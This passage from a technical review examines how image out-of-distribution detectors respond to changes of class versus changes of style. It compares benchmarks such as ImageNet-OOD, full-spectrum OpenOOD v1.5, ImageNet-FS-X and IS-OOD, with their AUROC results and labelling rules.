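The paper's broader claim, that detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift, is harder to establish because the two shifts have no common unit. A tattoo of a dog may differ more from the training images than a photograph of an unfamiliar tool does. Yang and colleagues tried to match the sizes of the shifts by measuring each image's distance from its nearest ImageNet neighbour, using features from a network trained without labels on other photographs. They sorted ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into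 100 groups each by this distance and fitted a line for each dataset relating distance to AUROC. For energy, the line for ImageNet-R started at an AUROC between 0.850 and 0.874, and the line for ImageNet-OOD between 0.755 and 0.779. The two ranges were also separate for ViM and ReAct, but overlapped for MSP. The result depends on whether the network's distances measure changes of style and subject equally well, which is difficult to check.

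### Why newer detectors might react to style

Yang and colleagues suggest that the newer detectors respond to particular visual patterns. They looked at the images on which the results of MSP and a newer detector differed most. ViM tended to flag images that resembled textures, and ASH-B tended to flag images containing text. OpenImage-O seemed to have more of both kinds of image than ImageNet-OOD, which would explain why these detectors did better on OpenImage-O.

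The examples fit this account but don't establish it, because they are a dozen extreme cases per dataset and the paper doesn't measure how common such images are. A stronger test would be to remove textures and text from OpenImage-O and check whether the gains disappear.

Another experiment used five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. Because these networks are untrained, detectors that use them should have no basis for separating ID from OOD images and should score an AUROC of about 0.5. They did so on ImageNet-OOD, which is good evidence that its images match ImageNet in low-level appearance. But they flagged blurred images as OOD and tended to classify noisy images and ImageNet-R as ID, so detector scores can respond to appearance even without training. This can't explain the main result, though, because detectors that use trained networks tend to flag ImageNet-R as OOD.

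For energy and Max-Logit, a simpler explanation may be the size of the logits. If a classifier gives two classes logits of 20 and 10, and a change in style halves both, MSP stays above 0.99 but the energy score falls from about 20 to about 10. One of the paper's examples fits this pattern. After zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier was still 98% confident in the right answer, and MSP still ranked the picture above 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD. With energy, its rank fell from above 99% to 83.7%. This is only one picture, and the explanation doesn't obviously extend to detectors such as ViM that also use distances between features.

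### The same pattern in a study from Hong Kong and Oxford

*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, by Wang, Vaze and Han, also tests the two shifts separately. For new classes, it uses SSB-easy and SSB-hard, as well as finer distinctions such as unfamiliar bird species. For covariate shift, it uses ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, which it counts as data to detect. These are some of the AUROCs for a ResNet-50, averaged over five runs.

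| Detector | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | SSB-easy | SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 64.63 | 80.53 | 80.16 | 75.01 |
| Max-Logit | 67.92 | 86.71 | 80.28 | 75.05 |
| Energy | 68.05 | 87.04 | 79.76 | 74.96 |
| Energy with ReAct | 66.88 | 83.92 | 79.76 | 74.99 |
| ODIN | 63.69 | 85.62 | 74.56 | 75.27 |

Here too, energy and Max-Logit differ from MSP by less than half a point on new classes but respond much more strongly to ImageNet-R. Wang and colleagues recommend energy and Max-Logit because they want a detector to flag covariate shift, while Yang and colleagues treat the same response as a fault.

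Results for two other detectors differ between the studies. ReAct did far worse than energy on ImageNet-OOD but made almost no difference on SSB. Wang and colleagues found that the best activation cap for ReAct varies between datasets, so its settings may explain the difference. ODIN was more than five points below MSP on SSB-easy but about one point above it on ImageNet-OOD in Yang and colleagues' test with a ResNet-50.

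The audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues weakens the SSB results. If 53.4% of SSB-easy images contain ImageNet classes, a detector that used only class would reach an AUROC of about 73, by the same calculation as for STL10. Max-Logit scored 80.28. Even if it ranked every image without an ImageNet class correctly, it must have ranked the others below ImageNet's own images about 63% of the time. The ImageNet objects in many of these images are probably small or in the background, but the benchmark still rewards the detector for missing them.

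Wang and colleagues also found that Outlier Exposure, which did very well on CIFAR-10, was much less useful for ImageNet. With scene photographs as the outliers and Max-Logit as the score, AUROC rose from 80.28 to 82.42 on SSB-easy but fell from 86.71 to 80.53 on ImageNet-R. With Flickr photographs as the outliers, AUROC fell on both datasets. They argue that the outliers used with CIFAR-10 happened to resemble the test data, and that it is much harder to find outliers that match everything an ImageNet classifier might be given.

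### Generating the two shifts

Mukhoti and colleagues generated their test images with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to make images that another can't distinguish from real ones. They added terms to control how much each image differed from the training data in appearance and class.

For look, they compared images through the features of a pre-trained network. For class, they used disagreement among several classifiers. If classifier $t$ of $T$ gives the probabilities $p_t(y \mid x)$, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, the disagreement is

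$$I(x) = H\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t(y \mid x)\right] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t H\left[p_t(y \mid x)\right]$$

Suppose two classifiers are given the same image. If both assign probability 1 to dog, $I$ is 0. If one assigns probability 1 to dog and the other assigns probability 1 to cat, $I$ is 0.69. If both assign 0.5 to dog and 0.5 to cat, $I$ is 0 again, because their predictions are the same.

The "Near OoD" images look like the training data, but the classifiers disagree about them. The classifiers agree about the "Shifted" images, even though these look different from the training data. For ImageNet, the Near OoD images turned out to be jumbled patches of real classes with no recognisable object. They count as new because classifiers disagree about them, which doesn't mean that they show a new kind of object.

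With every detector tested, the four ViTs had lower AUROCs on these images than on ImageNet-O, OpenImage-O and Textures. With ViT-B/16, MSP's AUROC was 90.8 on OpenImage-O and 75.72 on the generated images. Only Species was harder, and more than half of its images show ImageNet classes.

Energy scored 84.15 on the same generated images, more than eight points above MSP, but had no similar gain on ImageNet-OOD. The choice of network may partly explain this, since the gain on the generated images was only 3.4 points with a ResNet-50. But the two papers' results are hard to compare. For MSP with a ResNet-50 on OpenImage-O, Mukhoti and colleagues report an AUROC of 58.2 and Yang and colleagues report 84.0, a gap large enough to suggest that the networks or testing procedures differed.

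Mukhoti and colleagues didn't compute AUROC for the Shifted images, so we can't tell from these images whether detectors respond more to semantic or covariate shift. They measured calibration error instead, which is the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. For ViT-B/16, it rose from 3.62% on ordinary ImageNet images to 26.15% on the Shifted ones, so the classifier was badly overconfident.

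### Newer networks and pretraining

All 13 networks behind the main ImageNet-OOD results are convolutional and trained only on ImageNet-1K. Bitterwolf and colleagues got a different result on NINCO with a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, where Mahalanobis, ViM, Max-Logit and energy all clearly beat MSP. Across all the models they tested, however, only a variant of Mahalanobis and detectors based on cosine similarity improved on MSP fairly consistently.

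Some detectors that did well on NINCO failed on very simple images. With a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, ViM and Mahalanobis accepted every plain black image as ID, while MSP rejected them all. A detector that responds strongly to style evidently won't flag everything that looks strange.

It is hard to test whether pretraining removes the problem using ImageNet-OOD. Its images come from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on it has probably seen many of them, with labels. NINCO avoids most of this overlap but allows more variation in style.

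Researchers now use both datasets. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes them among its tests of new classes. How to treat covariate shift remains an open question. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests its detector on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, treating both as shifts that the detector should flag.

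Detectors built on CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, are also sensitive to style. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that AUROC was more than 20% lower when the ID images came from ImageNet-C instead of ImageNet-1K. Two methods that adapt CLIP using a few training images did noticeably worse on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of ordinary photographs. The paper concludes that this adaptation makes the detector depend more on the style of its training images.

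*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that training a ResNet-18 with Outlier Exposure improved detection on most datasets with new classes but could significantly reduce the classifier's ability to handle familiar classes under covariate shift.

In driving scenes, broader pretraining seems to help mainly with new objects. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared networks trained only on ImageNet with networks of the same design trained on broader data. The ImageNet networks were competitive at detecting fog and rain but much worse at detecting unfamiliar objects on the road. Broader data doesn't always help, since on NINCO, ViTs with CLIP pretraining did worse than the one pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

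## Full-spectrum benchmarks: counting a changed style as in-distribution

In the ImageNet-OOD tests, detectors often flagged familiar objects in an unfamiliar style. Whether that is a mistake depends on how the benchmark labels such pictures. For example, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs might identify one sketch of a dalmatian correctly and mistake another for a hyena. Researchers have labelled such sketches in four ways, and the table shows how a detector should treat them under each.

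| Labelling rule | Photo of a dalmatian, misnamed | Sketch, named correctly | Sketch, misnamed | Photo of a new class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shifted images out | Accept | Not tested | Not tested | Flag |
| Shifted images are OOD | Accept | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Shifted images are ID | Accept | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| Label by correctness | Flag | Accept | Flag | Flag |

### The case for each rule

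Most benchmarks leave the sketches out and test only whether a detector flags new classes, which everyone agrees it should. A detector that flags every sketch can therefore get the same score as one that accepts them all, although the difference matters to anyone whose users submit sketches.

The case for flagging both sketches is that classifiers are unreliable on them. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, report that a standard ResNet-50 correctly classified only 24.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images. Rejecting all of them would prevent about three errors for every correct answer lost. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* also counts shifted images as OOD, but separates them from images of new classes and argues that different shifts call for different responses. For instance, a noisy picture may only need denoising.

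This rule wastes the correct answer on the first sketch, and it wastes more correct answers as classifiers improve. It can also penalise good classification. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* treats ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A (photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong) as OOD data for CLIP models adapted with one or four images per class. More training images didn't always improve detection. The paper suggests that the adapted models generalise well and so become overconfident on OOD images. But all of these images show ImageNet classes, so some of the confident predictions may be right.

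Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue for accepting both sketches, because the main goal of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training distribution. Zhang and colleagues add that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call an odd-looking dog something new. They also point out that a classifier usually withholds its answer when the detector flags an image, so flagging shifted images wastes any robustness the classifier has. The rule's weak point is the second sketch, where the benchmark rewards a detector for letting the hyena through.

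Averly and Chao prefer the fourth rule, under which the detector should accept an image if the classifier labels it correctly and flag it otherwise. They point out that the second and third rules are special cases of this one. Calling every shifted image OOD amounts to assuming that the classifier gets them all wrong, and calling every one ID amounts to assuming that it gets them all right.

Labelling by correctness has drawbacks. Replacing the classifier changes the labels, so the benchmark is no longer a fixed test. A correct name may also be a lucky guess. And the rule groups misnamed sketches with unknown animals, although the first problem requires a better classifier and the second a new class. A biologist looking for unfamiliar species, for example, would not want a list full of blurred photographs of familiar ones.

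So the third rule suits someone who wants to know whether a picture shows something new, the fourth suits someone who wants to know whether to trust the classifier's answer, and no single set of labels can serve both.

### Full-spectrum detection

Yang, Zhou and Liu named their setting full-spectrum OOD detection. Like SC-OOD, it counts an image as ID if it shows a training class, but it deliberately includes images that look very different from the training data. It divides test images into four groups: training ID (new images from the same source as the training data), covariate-shifted ID, near-OOD and far-OOD. A detector should give the first two groups higher scores than the last two.

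They built three benchmarks, each with its own classifier.

| Benchmark | Training ID | Covariate-shifted ID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS | MNIST | SVHN, USPS | notMNIST, FashionMNIST | Textures, CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet, Places365 |
| OBJECTS | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-10, CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, FashionMNIST, Textures, CIFAR-100-C |
| COVID | Chest X-rays from BIMCV, a Spanish image bank | Chest X-rays from two other sources | Bone X-rays, CT scans | MNIST, CIFAR-10, Textures, TinyImageNet |

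USPS is another set of handwritten digits, and notMNIST contains letters. A "-C" marks a corrupted version of a dataset. For ImageNet-10, Yang and colleagues picked five ImageNet classes to match each CIFAR-10 class, such as floatplane and warplane for airplane, and took 200 test images from each. The COVID classifier is meant to detect signs of COVID-19, and there are only 132 shifted images from one source and 243 from the other, all positive cases.

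The SVHN house numbers, which are OOD in the CIFAR benchmarks, are ID here because the classifier's classes are digits.

### How shifted images lower the score

On DIGITS, adding the shifted images ruined most detectors. The table gives AUROC with notMNIST as the OOD data.

| Detector | MNIST as the only ID data | With SVHN and USPS added to ID |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.77 | 32.54 |
| ODIN | 89.85 | 29.04 |
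| Energy | 99.67 | 25.49 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.44 | 79.10 |
| SEM | 99.50 | 96.74 |

Because AUROC counts correctly ranked pairs, the AUROC of a mixed ID set is a weighted average. If $w$ is the share of ID images that come from the original source, then

$$A_{full} = w\,A_{train} + (1-w)\,A_{shifted}$$

DIGITS has 10,000 MNIST test images, 26,032 from SVHN and 9,298 from USPS, so $w$ is 0.22. For the energy score, putting 25.49 and 99.67 into the formula gives an $A_{shifted}$ of about 4.5, so the detector scored the letter higher than the shifted digit in more than 95% of pairs. MNIST and notMNIST have similar plain backgrounds, while SVHN's house numbers are cropped from colour photographs, and the energy score tracked this difference in appearance.

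FPR95 gets worse for the same reason. To accept 95% of the ID images, the threshold has to be lower than the scores of most house numbers, and nearly every letter also scores above it. The energy score's FPR95 on notMNIST rose from 1.77% to 99.99%.

The size of the fall in AUROC depends on the proportion of ID images that are shifted, as well as on the detector. In DIGITS, more than three-quarters of the ID images are shifted. With equal numbers of original and shifted ID images, the same detector's AUROC would have been about 52.

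### SEM: dividing out the style

SEM, the detector that Yang and colleagues propose, tries to remove the part of the score that comes from style. It assumes that an image's features combine a semantic part $x_s$ and a style part $x_n$ that vary independently, so that $p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$. Dividing by the style probability then leaves the semantic one:

$$S_{SEM}(x) = \log p(x_s) = \log \frac{p(x)}{p(x_n)}$$

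The network has no separate output for style, so SEM estimates $p(x_n)$ from the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first layer, which mostly reflect properties such as contrast and colour. It estimates $p(x)$ from the features near the end of the network. Both estimates come from fitting a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped clusters, to the training images.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a photograph of a dog has a $\log p(x)$ of −10 and a $\log p(x_n)$ of −4. A sketch of a dog has lower values, −18 and −12. A photograph of a sofa, which has an unfamiliar subject but an ordinary look, has −18 and −4. The sketch and the sofa have the same $\log p(x)$, so $p(x)$ alone can't separate them. SEM subtracts the second value from the first, which gives −6 for both dogs and −14 for the sofa.

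The cancellation won't be exact for real images, because subject and style are often related, as when most ships appear against blue water. The two probabilities also come from different layers, so the second isn't strictly a factor of the first.

An ablation on DIGITS suggests that cancelling style accounted for only a small part of SEM's success with near-OOD data. Using $p(x)$ alone gave a mean near-OOD AUROC of 87.28, and adding the division that cancels style raised it to 88.47. The division helped more on far-OOD data, raising the mean from 60.80 to 69.73.

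On the standard version of DIGITS, which has no shifted images, SEM also did much worse than energy on Textures, with an AUROC of 77.26 against 99.93. On OBJECTS, SEM had a better near-OOD AUROC than energy (75.73 against 65.91) but a worse FPR95 (86.77% against 82.71%). Its clearest win was on COVID, where it scored 99.51 on the CT scans and MSP scored 11.31.

Yang and colleagues also tested the style statistics alone as a detector on standard DIGITS. The AUROC was 99.79 on notMNIST and above 99.9 on the other five OOD datasets, better overall than any of the established detectors. A detector can therefore score almost perfectly on this benchmark with hardly any information about what the pictures show. The established detectors based on the classifier's outputs probably rely on style too, since their scores fell sharply when SVHN and USPS were counted as ID, although this doesn't prove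 it.

### OpenOOD v1.5 and its ImageNet results

DIGITS and OBJECTS use small images. Zhang and colleagues brought the full-spectrum setting to ImageNet in OpenOOD v1.5, whose standard benchmarks are as follows.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
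| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-200 is a subset of ImageNet with the same 200 classes as ImageNet-R, for people who lack the compute to train on the full dataset. Zhang and colleagues left out the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet files whose artefacts Tack and colleagues had criticised. For the CIFAR benchmarks, they sorted OOD datasets into near and far by content. They found no clear way to do that for ImageNet, with its 1,000 varied classes, so they grouped the datasets by how difficult they were for detectors.

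The two ImageNet benchmarks also have full-spectrum versions, which add three kinds of shifted images to the ID side and leave the OOD side unchanged. For ImageNet-1K, the additions are all of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2, plus 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, drawn evenly from 15 types of corruption at five strengths.

Most detectors lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K. The table shows four of them with a ResNet-50. GradNorm scores an image by the gradients it produces in the network, and SHE compares the image's features with stored features of the training images. MOS trains the classifier on both individual classes and groups of related classes.

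| Detector | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Fall | Implied AUROC of shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 60.79 | 15.2 | 47 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 | 12.6 | 50 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 | 10.3 | 53 |
| MOS | 72.85 | 66.17 | 6.7 | 60 |

The last column comes from the weighted-average formula. The ID test set has 45,000 ordinary images and about 50,000 shifted ones, so $w$ is 0.47. With MSP and SHE, shifted images of known classes scored no higher, on average, than images of new classes. The two groups' scores overlap too much for any threshold to separate them.

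Far-OOD data was easier to separate from the shifted images, although MSP still fell from 85.23 to 72.32 and GradNorm from 90.25 to 83.49. The shifted images scored lower than ordinary ones, but many far-OOD images scored even lower.

The classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.18% on ordinary test images to 54.35% on the full-spectrum ID set, which implies only about 35% on the shifted images alone. The benchmark therefore rewards detectors for accepting some 50,000 shifted images, about two-thirds of which the classifier mislabels. A low full-spectrum score may mean that a detector is too sensitive to style, or that it flags images the classifier is likely to mislabel.

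Improving the classifier may help with both. AugMix, which trains a network on blends of altered copies of each image, raised accuracy on the full-spectrum ID set to 57.46%. It also raised SHE's near-OOD AUROC from 61.21 to 69.66, the best full-spectrum near-OOD result that Zhang and colleagues report for ImageNet-1K. MSP gained only 2.4 points. On far-OOD data, AugMix left SHE's score unchanged and made GradNorm's slightly worse.

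### Labels that depend on the classifier

Under Averly and Chao's rule, the two-thirds of shifted images that the ResNet-50 misnames become images to flag. Misnamed ordinary photographs do too, and so does everything from a new class, since the classifier can't possibly name it. The share of each shifted dataset that a detector should accept is simply the classifier's accuracy on it, in percent:

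| Classifier | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.4 | 24.1 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP with ResNet-50 | 59.5 | 35.5 | 60.6 | 22.8 |
| CLIP with ViT-L/14 | 75.8 | 59.6 | 87.7 | 70.7 |

A detector should flag every image in ImageNet-A with the first classifier, but accept most of them with the third. Replacing the ordinary ResNet-50 with CLIP's version changes the label of at least 24% of ImageNet-R from "flag" to "accept", and at least 13% of ImageNet-V2 from "accept" to "flag". The true numbers are probably higher, because some images in each dataset will have switched in each direction. If the new classifier recognises the misnamed dalmatian, for example, the detector should accept it, even though the sketch hasn't changed.

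One of Averly and Chao's measurements shows how much the choice of rule matters. With the ordinary ResNet-50 and a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet, MSP accepted 65.7% of the sketches. That is the false positive rate if sketches count as OOD, but a full-spectrum benchmark counts the 34.3% that MSP rejected as the errors. The classifier labeled only 24.1% of the sketches correctly, so MSP accepted at least 41.6% of all the sketches with a wrong label.

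Counting shifted images as OOD also makes a better classifier look worse. On ImageNet-R, MSP accepted 71.6% of the images as in-distribution with the ordinary ResNet-50 and 96.1% with CLIP's ViT-L/14, which recognises them much better.

Averly and Chao compared MSP, Max-Logit, energy, ViM and GradNorm on a range of classifiers. MSP was best at separating correct from incorrect answers on ordinary ImageNet images, and generally best on shifted ones. That makes sense because softmax training directly rewards confidence in the right class. No detector was consistently best at flagging new classes.

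They also set the threshold differently, requiring the detector to accept 95% of only the correctly classified ID images. The usual FPR95 threshold also has to let in many misclassified ID images, which tend to have low scores, so the new threshold can be stricter. With it, all five detectors let through fewer images of new classes, and MSP improved the most, catching up with the newer methods. Some of the newer methods' apparent advantage had come from accepting misclassified ID images, as with Max-Logit on ImageNet-OOD.

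Errors were usually easier to detect in more accurate classifiers. One exception was a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe that includes label smoothing and longer training. It was more accurate than many of the others, but its wrong answers were harder to distinguish from its right ones. Averly and Chao suspect that some of these training techniques make overconfidence worse.

### Shifted images on both sides

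OpenOOD v1.5 adds drawings and blurred photographs only to the ID side and keeps the ordinary datasets on the OOD side. A changed style is therefore correlated with the ID label, whereas in the older benchmarks it was correlated with the OOD label. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* removes this correlation by adding shifted images to both sides.

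It starts with ImageNet-X, which divides ImageNet's classes into 500 ID and 500 OOD classes. The benchmark groups the classes by their parent in WordNet and splits each group in half where it can, so that dalmatian is ID and Great Pyrenees is OOD. All the images come from one dataset, which keeps differences in style small. However, the ID and OOD classes aren't always close in meaning. With 1,000 classes in 558 groups, at least 116 groups contain a single class, which has no sibling on the other side of the split.

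ImageNet-FS-X applies the same division to ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C, so a drawing of a dalmatian counts as ID and a drawing of a Great Pyrenees counts as OOD.

This changes how much a detector's AUROC falls when its score reacts to style. Suppose a photograph of a known class scores 10, a new class lowers the score by 2 and a drawing lowers it by 3. A photograph of a new class then scores 8, a drawing of a known class 7 and a drawing of a new class 5. With photographs only, AUROC is 1. If drawings make up half of the ID set and none of the OOD set, AUROC falls to 0.5, because drawings of known classes (7) score below photographs of new classes (8). If drawings make up half of both sets, the detector ranks three of the four kinds of pair correctly and AUROC is 0.75.

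The results for nine CLIP-based detectors fit this. Their scores fall less than in OpenOOD v1.5, although the networks and OOD classes also differ. The first five detectors in the table use CLIP without further training on ImageNet (zero-shot), and the last four adapt it with up to 16 images per class (few-shot). "Common OOD" pools iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID. The numbers are AUROC.

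| Detector | Common OOD | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | Fall from X to FS-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.52 | 74.32 | 68.83 | 5.5 |
| GL-MCM | 92.08 | 75.36 | 70.79 | 4.6 |
| NegLabel | 94.83 | 72.15 | 68.50 | 3.7 |
| EOE | 93.11 | 77.07 | 71.76 | 5.3 |
| CLIPN-A | 93.76 | 77.08 | 69.81 | 7.3 |
| CoOp | 92.38 | 76.63 | 69.41 | 7.2 |
| LoCoOp | 93.49 | 73.74 | 68.40 | 5.3 |
| NegPrompt | 92.73 | 80.95 | 75.14 | 5.8 |
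| IDPrompt | 90.35 | 67.42 | 62.28 | 5.1 |

Adding the shifted images hardly changed the order of the detectors, with a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.90 between ImageNet-X and ImageNet-FS-X. The correlation between the common OOD datasets and ImageNet-X is only 0.22, and NegLabel drops from first to eighth. For these detectors, the choice of new classes affected the ranking much more than the added changes of style did. Nine detectors with such close scores are not enough to establish this in general. All nine also use CLIP, whose varied training data may have made them more alike in how they handle style.

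The table only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that few-shot adaptation makes detectors more dependent on style. The few-shot methods fall by 5.9 points on average and the others by 5.3, and CLIPN-A, a zero-shot method, falls the most.

The same researchers built Wilds-FS-X from photographs and satellite images in which the shifts arise naturally. In iWildCam, animals appear in front of cameras at new locations, and in FMoW, the satellite images come from different years. All nine detectors had an AUROC between 51 and 56 on FMoW, barely better than guessing. NegLabel had the best AUROC on iWildCam, at 78.74, but zero-shot CLIP named fewer than 15% of the known animals correctly. By Averly and Chao's rule, a detector should therefore flag most of the images that iWildCam counts as in-distribution.

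Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, also shift both the ID and OOD images, reasoning that fog or a change of lighting affects familiar and unfamiliar objects alike. They apply the same 15 corruptions to both sets at full strength. In their ImageNet tests, detectors that rely on statistics of the training data, such as Mahalanobis, ViM and kNN, dropped to an AUROC of around 0.5.

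Their own method, DART, sorts each incoming batch into likely ID and likely OOD images, tracks the average features of each group, and scores an image by which average it is closer to. It doesn't compare images with the training data, and both averages shift as the weather changes. On the corrupted ImageNet tests, DART's AUROC was at least nine points higher than that of any other method tested. However, DART needs a stream of test images, and in the main tests half of every batch was OOD. Finding two groups is probably harder when new objects are rare.

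## Grading shift by degree: IS-OOD and the MOOD materials benchmark

The benchmarks so far label every test image as either ID or OOD, but some new classes are hard to label this way. A viola is not a violin, but a classifier that has a violin class and no viola class is barely wrong when it answers "violin". ImageNet-OOD leaves such pairs out. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Long, Zhang, Shan and Chen, compares the problem to the sorites paradox, in which someone removes grains of sand from a heap one at a time and no single grain marks the point where it stops being a heap. They argue that nobody can state exactly how different an image must be to count as OOD, so a benchmark should measure how different it is. Near-OOD and far-OOD groups do this coarsely.

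The paper's own examples are easier to settle than the viola. They include an "African bush elephant", when "African elephant" is an ID class, and an "athlete" wearing a T-shirt, when "T-shirt" is an ID class. Both pictures show a training class, so careful sorting could correct the labels. Grading by degree is more useful for classes that are new but very similar to training classes.

### How LAID separates class from style

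The IS-OOD (Incremental Shift OOD) benchmark grades ImageNet-21K images by how far they are from ImageNet-1K in class and in style. Its grading method, Language Aligned Image feature Decomposition (LAID), uses CLIP, which turns images and phrases into feature vectors and places an image close to a phrase that describes it. Large image collections seldom have style labels, but the style in a phrase is easy to change, so LAID learns from text how to separate class from style.

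Suppose the starting phrase is "a photo of a dog". "A photo of a sofa" changes the class, and "a sketch of a dog" changes the style. LAID multiplies each feature vector by a matrix $W$, then treats the first half of the result as the semantic part and the second half as the covariate part. Training adjusts $W$ so that the two dogs are close together in the semantic half and the two photos are close together in the covariate half. If $T$ is the starting phrase, $T^{ss}$ the one with a new class and $T^{cs}$ the one with a new style, the two losses are

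$$L_{sem} = d(T_{sem}, T^{cs}_{sem}) - d(T_{sem}, T^{ss}_{sem}) + \alpha$$

$$L_{cov} = d(T_{cov}, T^{ss}_{cov}) - d(T_{cov}, T^{cs}_{cov}) + \alpha$$

where $d$ is cosine distance and $\alpha$ is a margin. (The paper prints the same distance twice in the second formula, which would make that loss constant, so this is presumably what it means.) A third term keeps $W$ orthogonal, so that it only rotates or reflects the vectors and loses no information.

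CLIP places images and text in the same space, so LAID can apply the finished matrix to images. An image's semantic shift is its distance from the tenth-nearest ImageNet-1K image in the semantic half. Its covariate shift is the corresponding distance in the other half. Using the tenth neighbour makes the measure less sensitive to one odd match.

Long and colleagues divide each scale into eight levels, which gives 64 bins for about 11.6 million images. Subspecies of familiar animals have a low semantic level, and gaskets have a high one. Long and colleagues don't say whether they removed the 1,000 training classes from this pool. If they didn't, the lowest semantic level includes ordinary ID photographs that count as OOD.

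The two kinds of shift also tend to occur together. The bin with the lowest level on both scales has 472,201 images, while the bin with the lowest semantic level and the highest covariate level has none. The average covariate level, calculated from the published counts, rises from 1.6 at semantic level 1 to 5.0 at semantic level 8.

To fill the gaps, Long and colleagues generated a second dataset, Syn-IS, with 5,000 images in each of the 64 bins. They combined ImageNet-21K labels with 51 styles, such as watercolour, pixel art and papercut, to make prompts for an image generator. The levels come from the prompts, so an image keeps its level even if the generator didn't follow the prompt closely.

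### How detectors respond to each kind of shift

Each test compares one bin with the ImageNet-1K test images, using a ResNet-50. Long and colleagues average AUROC over the bins at each level and fit a straight line through the averages. If $A_i$ is the average at level $i$, the slope is

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8} (A_i - \bar{A})(i - 4.5)}{\sum_{i=1}^{8} (i - 4.5)^2}$$

The paper defines a detector's sensitivity as the absolute change in AUROC per level. The table includes the sign to show whether AUROC rises or falls. DICE computes the logits from only the most important weights in the last layer, and RankFeat removes the dominant component from the network's features.

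| Detector | ImageNet-21K, semantic | ImageNet-21K, covariate | Syn-IS, semantic | Syn-IS, covariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.59 | −1.95 | +2.33 | +0.23 |
| ODIN | +5.26 | −0.46 | +2.71 | +0.72 |
| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.71 | +2.91 |
| kNN | +6.64 | −2.18 | +3.30 | +1.71 |
| ASH | +5.56 | −1.73 | +3.52 | +0.75 |
| DICE | +4.52 | −1.29 | +2.96 | −0.13 |
| GradNorm | +1.27 | −0.56 | +2.85 | −0.72 |
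| RankFeat | +0.79 | +0.83 | +0.91 | −1.03 |

On ImageNet-21K, MSP's line rises by 39 points between the first and last semantic levels, and most detectors do much better on distant classes than on close ones. MSP's line also falls by nearly 14 points along the covariate scale, a sizable drop, although Long and colleagues conclude that semantic shift matters most and that covariate shift changes AUROC little. The true effect of covariate shift may be larger, because the bins with high covariate shift mostly contain distant classes, which are easier to detect. The slopes also can't show which kind of shift matters more in general, because one level of class difference has no natural equivalent in style.

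Five detectors have negative covariate slopes on ImageNet-21K and positive ones on Syn-IS. Long and colleagues suggest that a moderate change of style makes the class harder to recognise, while an extreme one, such as papercut, is enough on its own for a detector to flag the image. The Mahalanobis score reacts most strongly on Syn-IS, where its covariate slope is slightly steeper than its semantic one. Generated images may also differ from photographs in ways unrelated to the requested style, so comparing the two datasets doesn't isolate the effect of extreme styles.

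Every image in both datasets counts as OOD, so a detector gets credit for flagging one because of its style. IS-OOD therefore can't show whether the detector would accept a papercut of a familiar class, which is what the full-spectrum benchmarks test.

The paper suggests that GradNorm relies less on semantic shift than most detectors do. Its semantic slope on ImageNet-21K fits that, but on Syn-IS the slope is steeper than MSP's. A steep semantic slope is not always the good sign that Long and colleagues take it to be, because a perfect detector would score 100 at every level and have a slope of zero. kNN has the steepest semantic slope on ImageNet-21K, but its AUROC over the whole dataset is only 65.4, compared with 74.1 for ODIN.

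The choice of levels also affects the ranking. GradNorm is third of the eight detectors on all of ImageNet-21K, with an AUROC of 70.1, but sixth on the images with larger semantic shifts, with 73.0. MSP rises from 68.0 to 79.5 between the same two sets. Long and colleagues present these gains as evidence that the whole dataset contains mislabelled images. The gains alone can't show this, because distant classes should be easier to detect even if every label is right.

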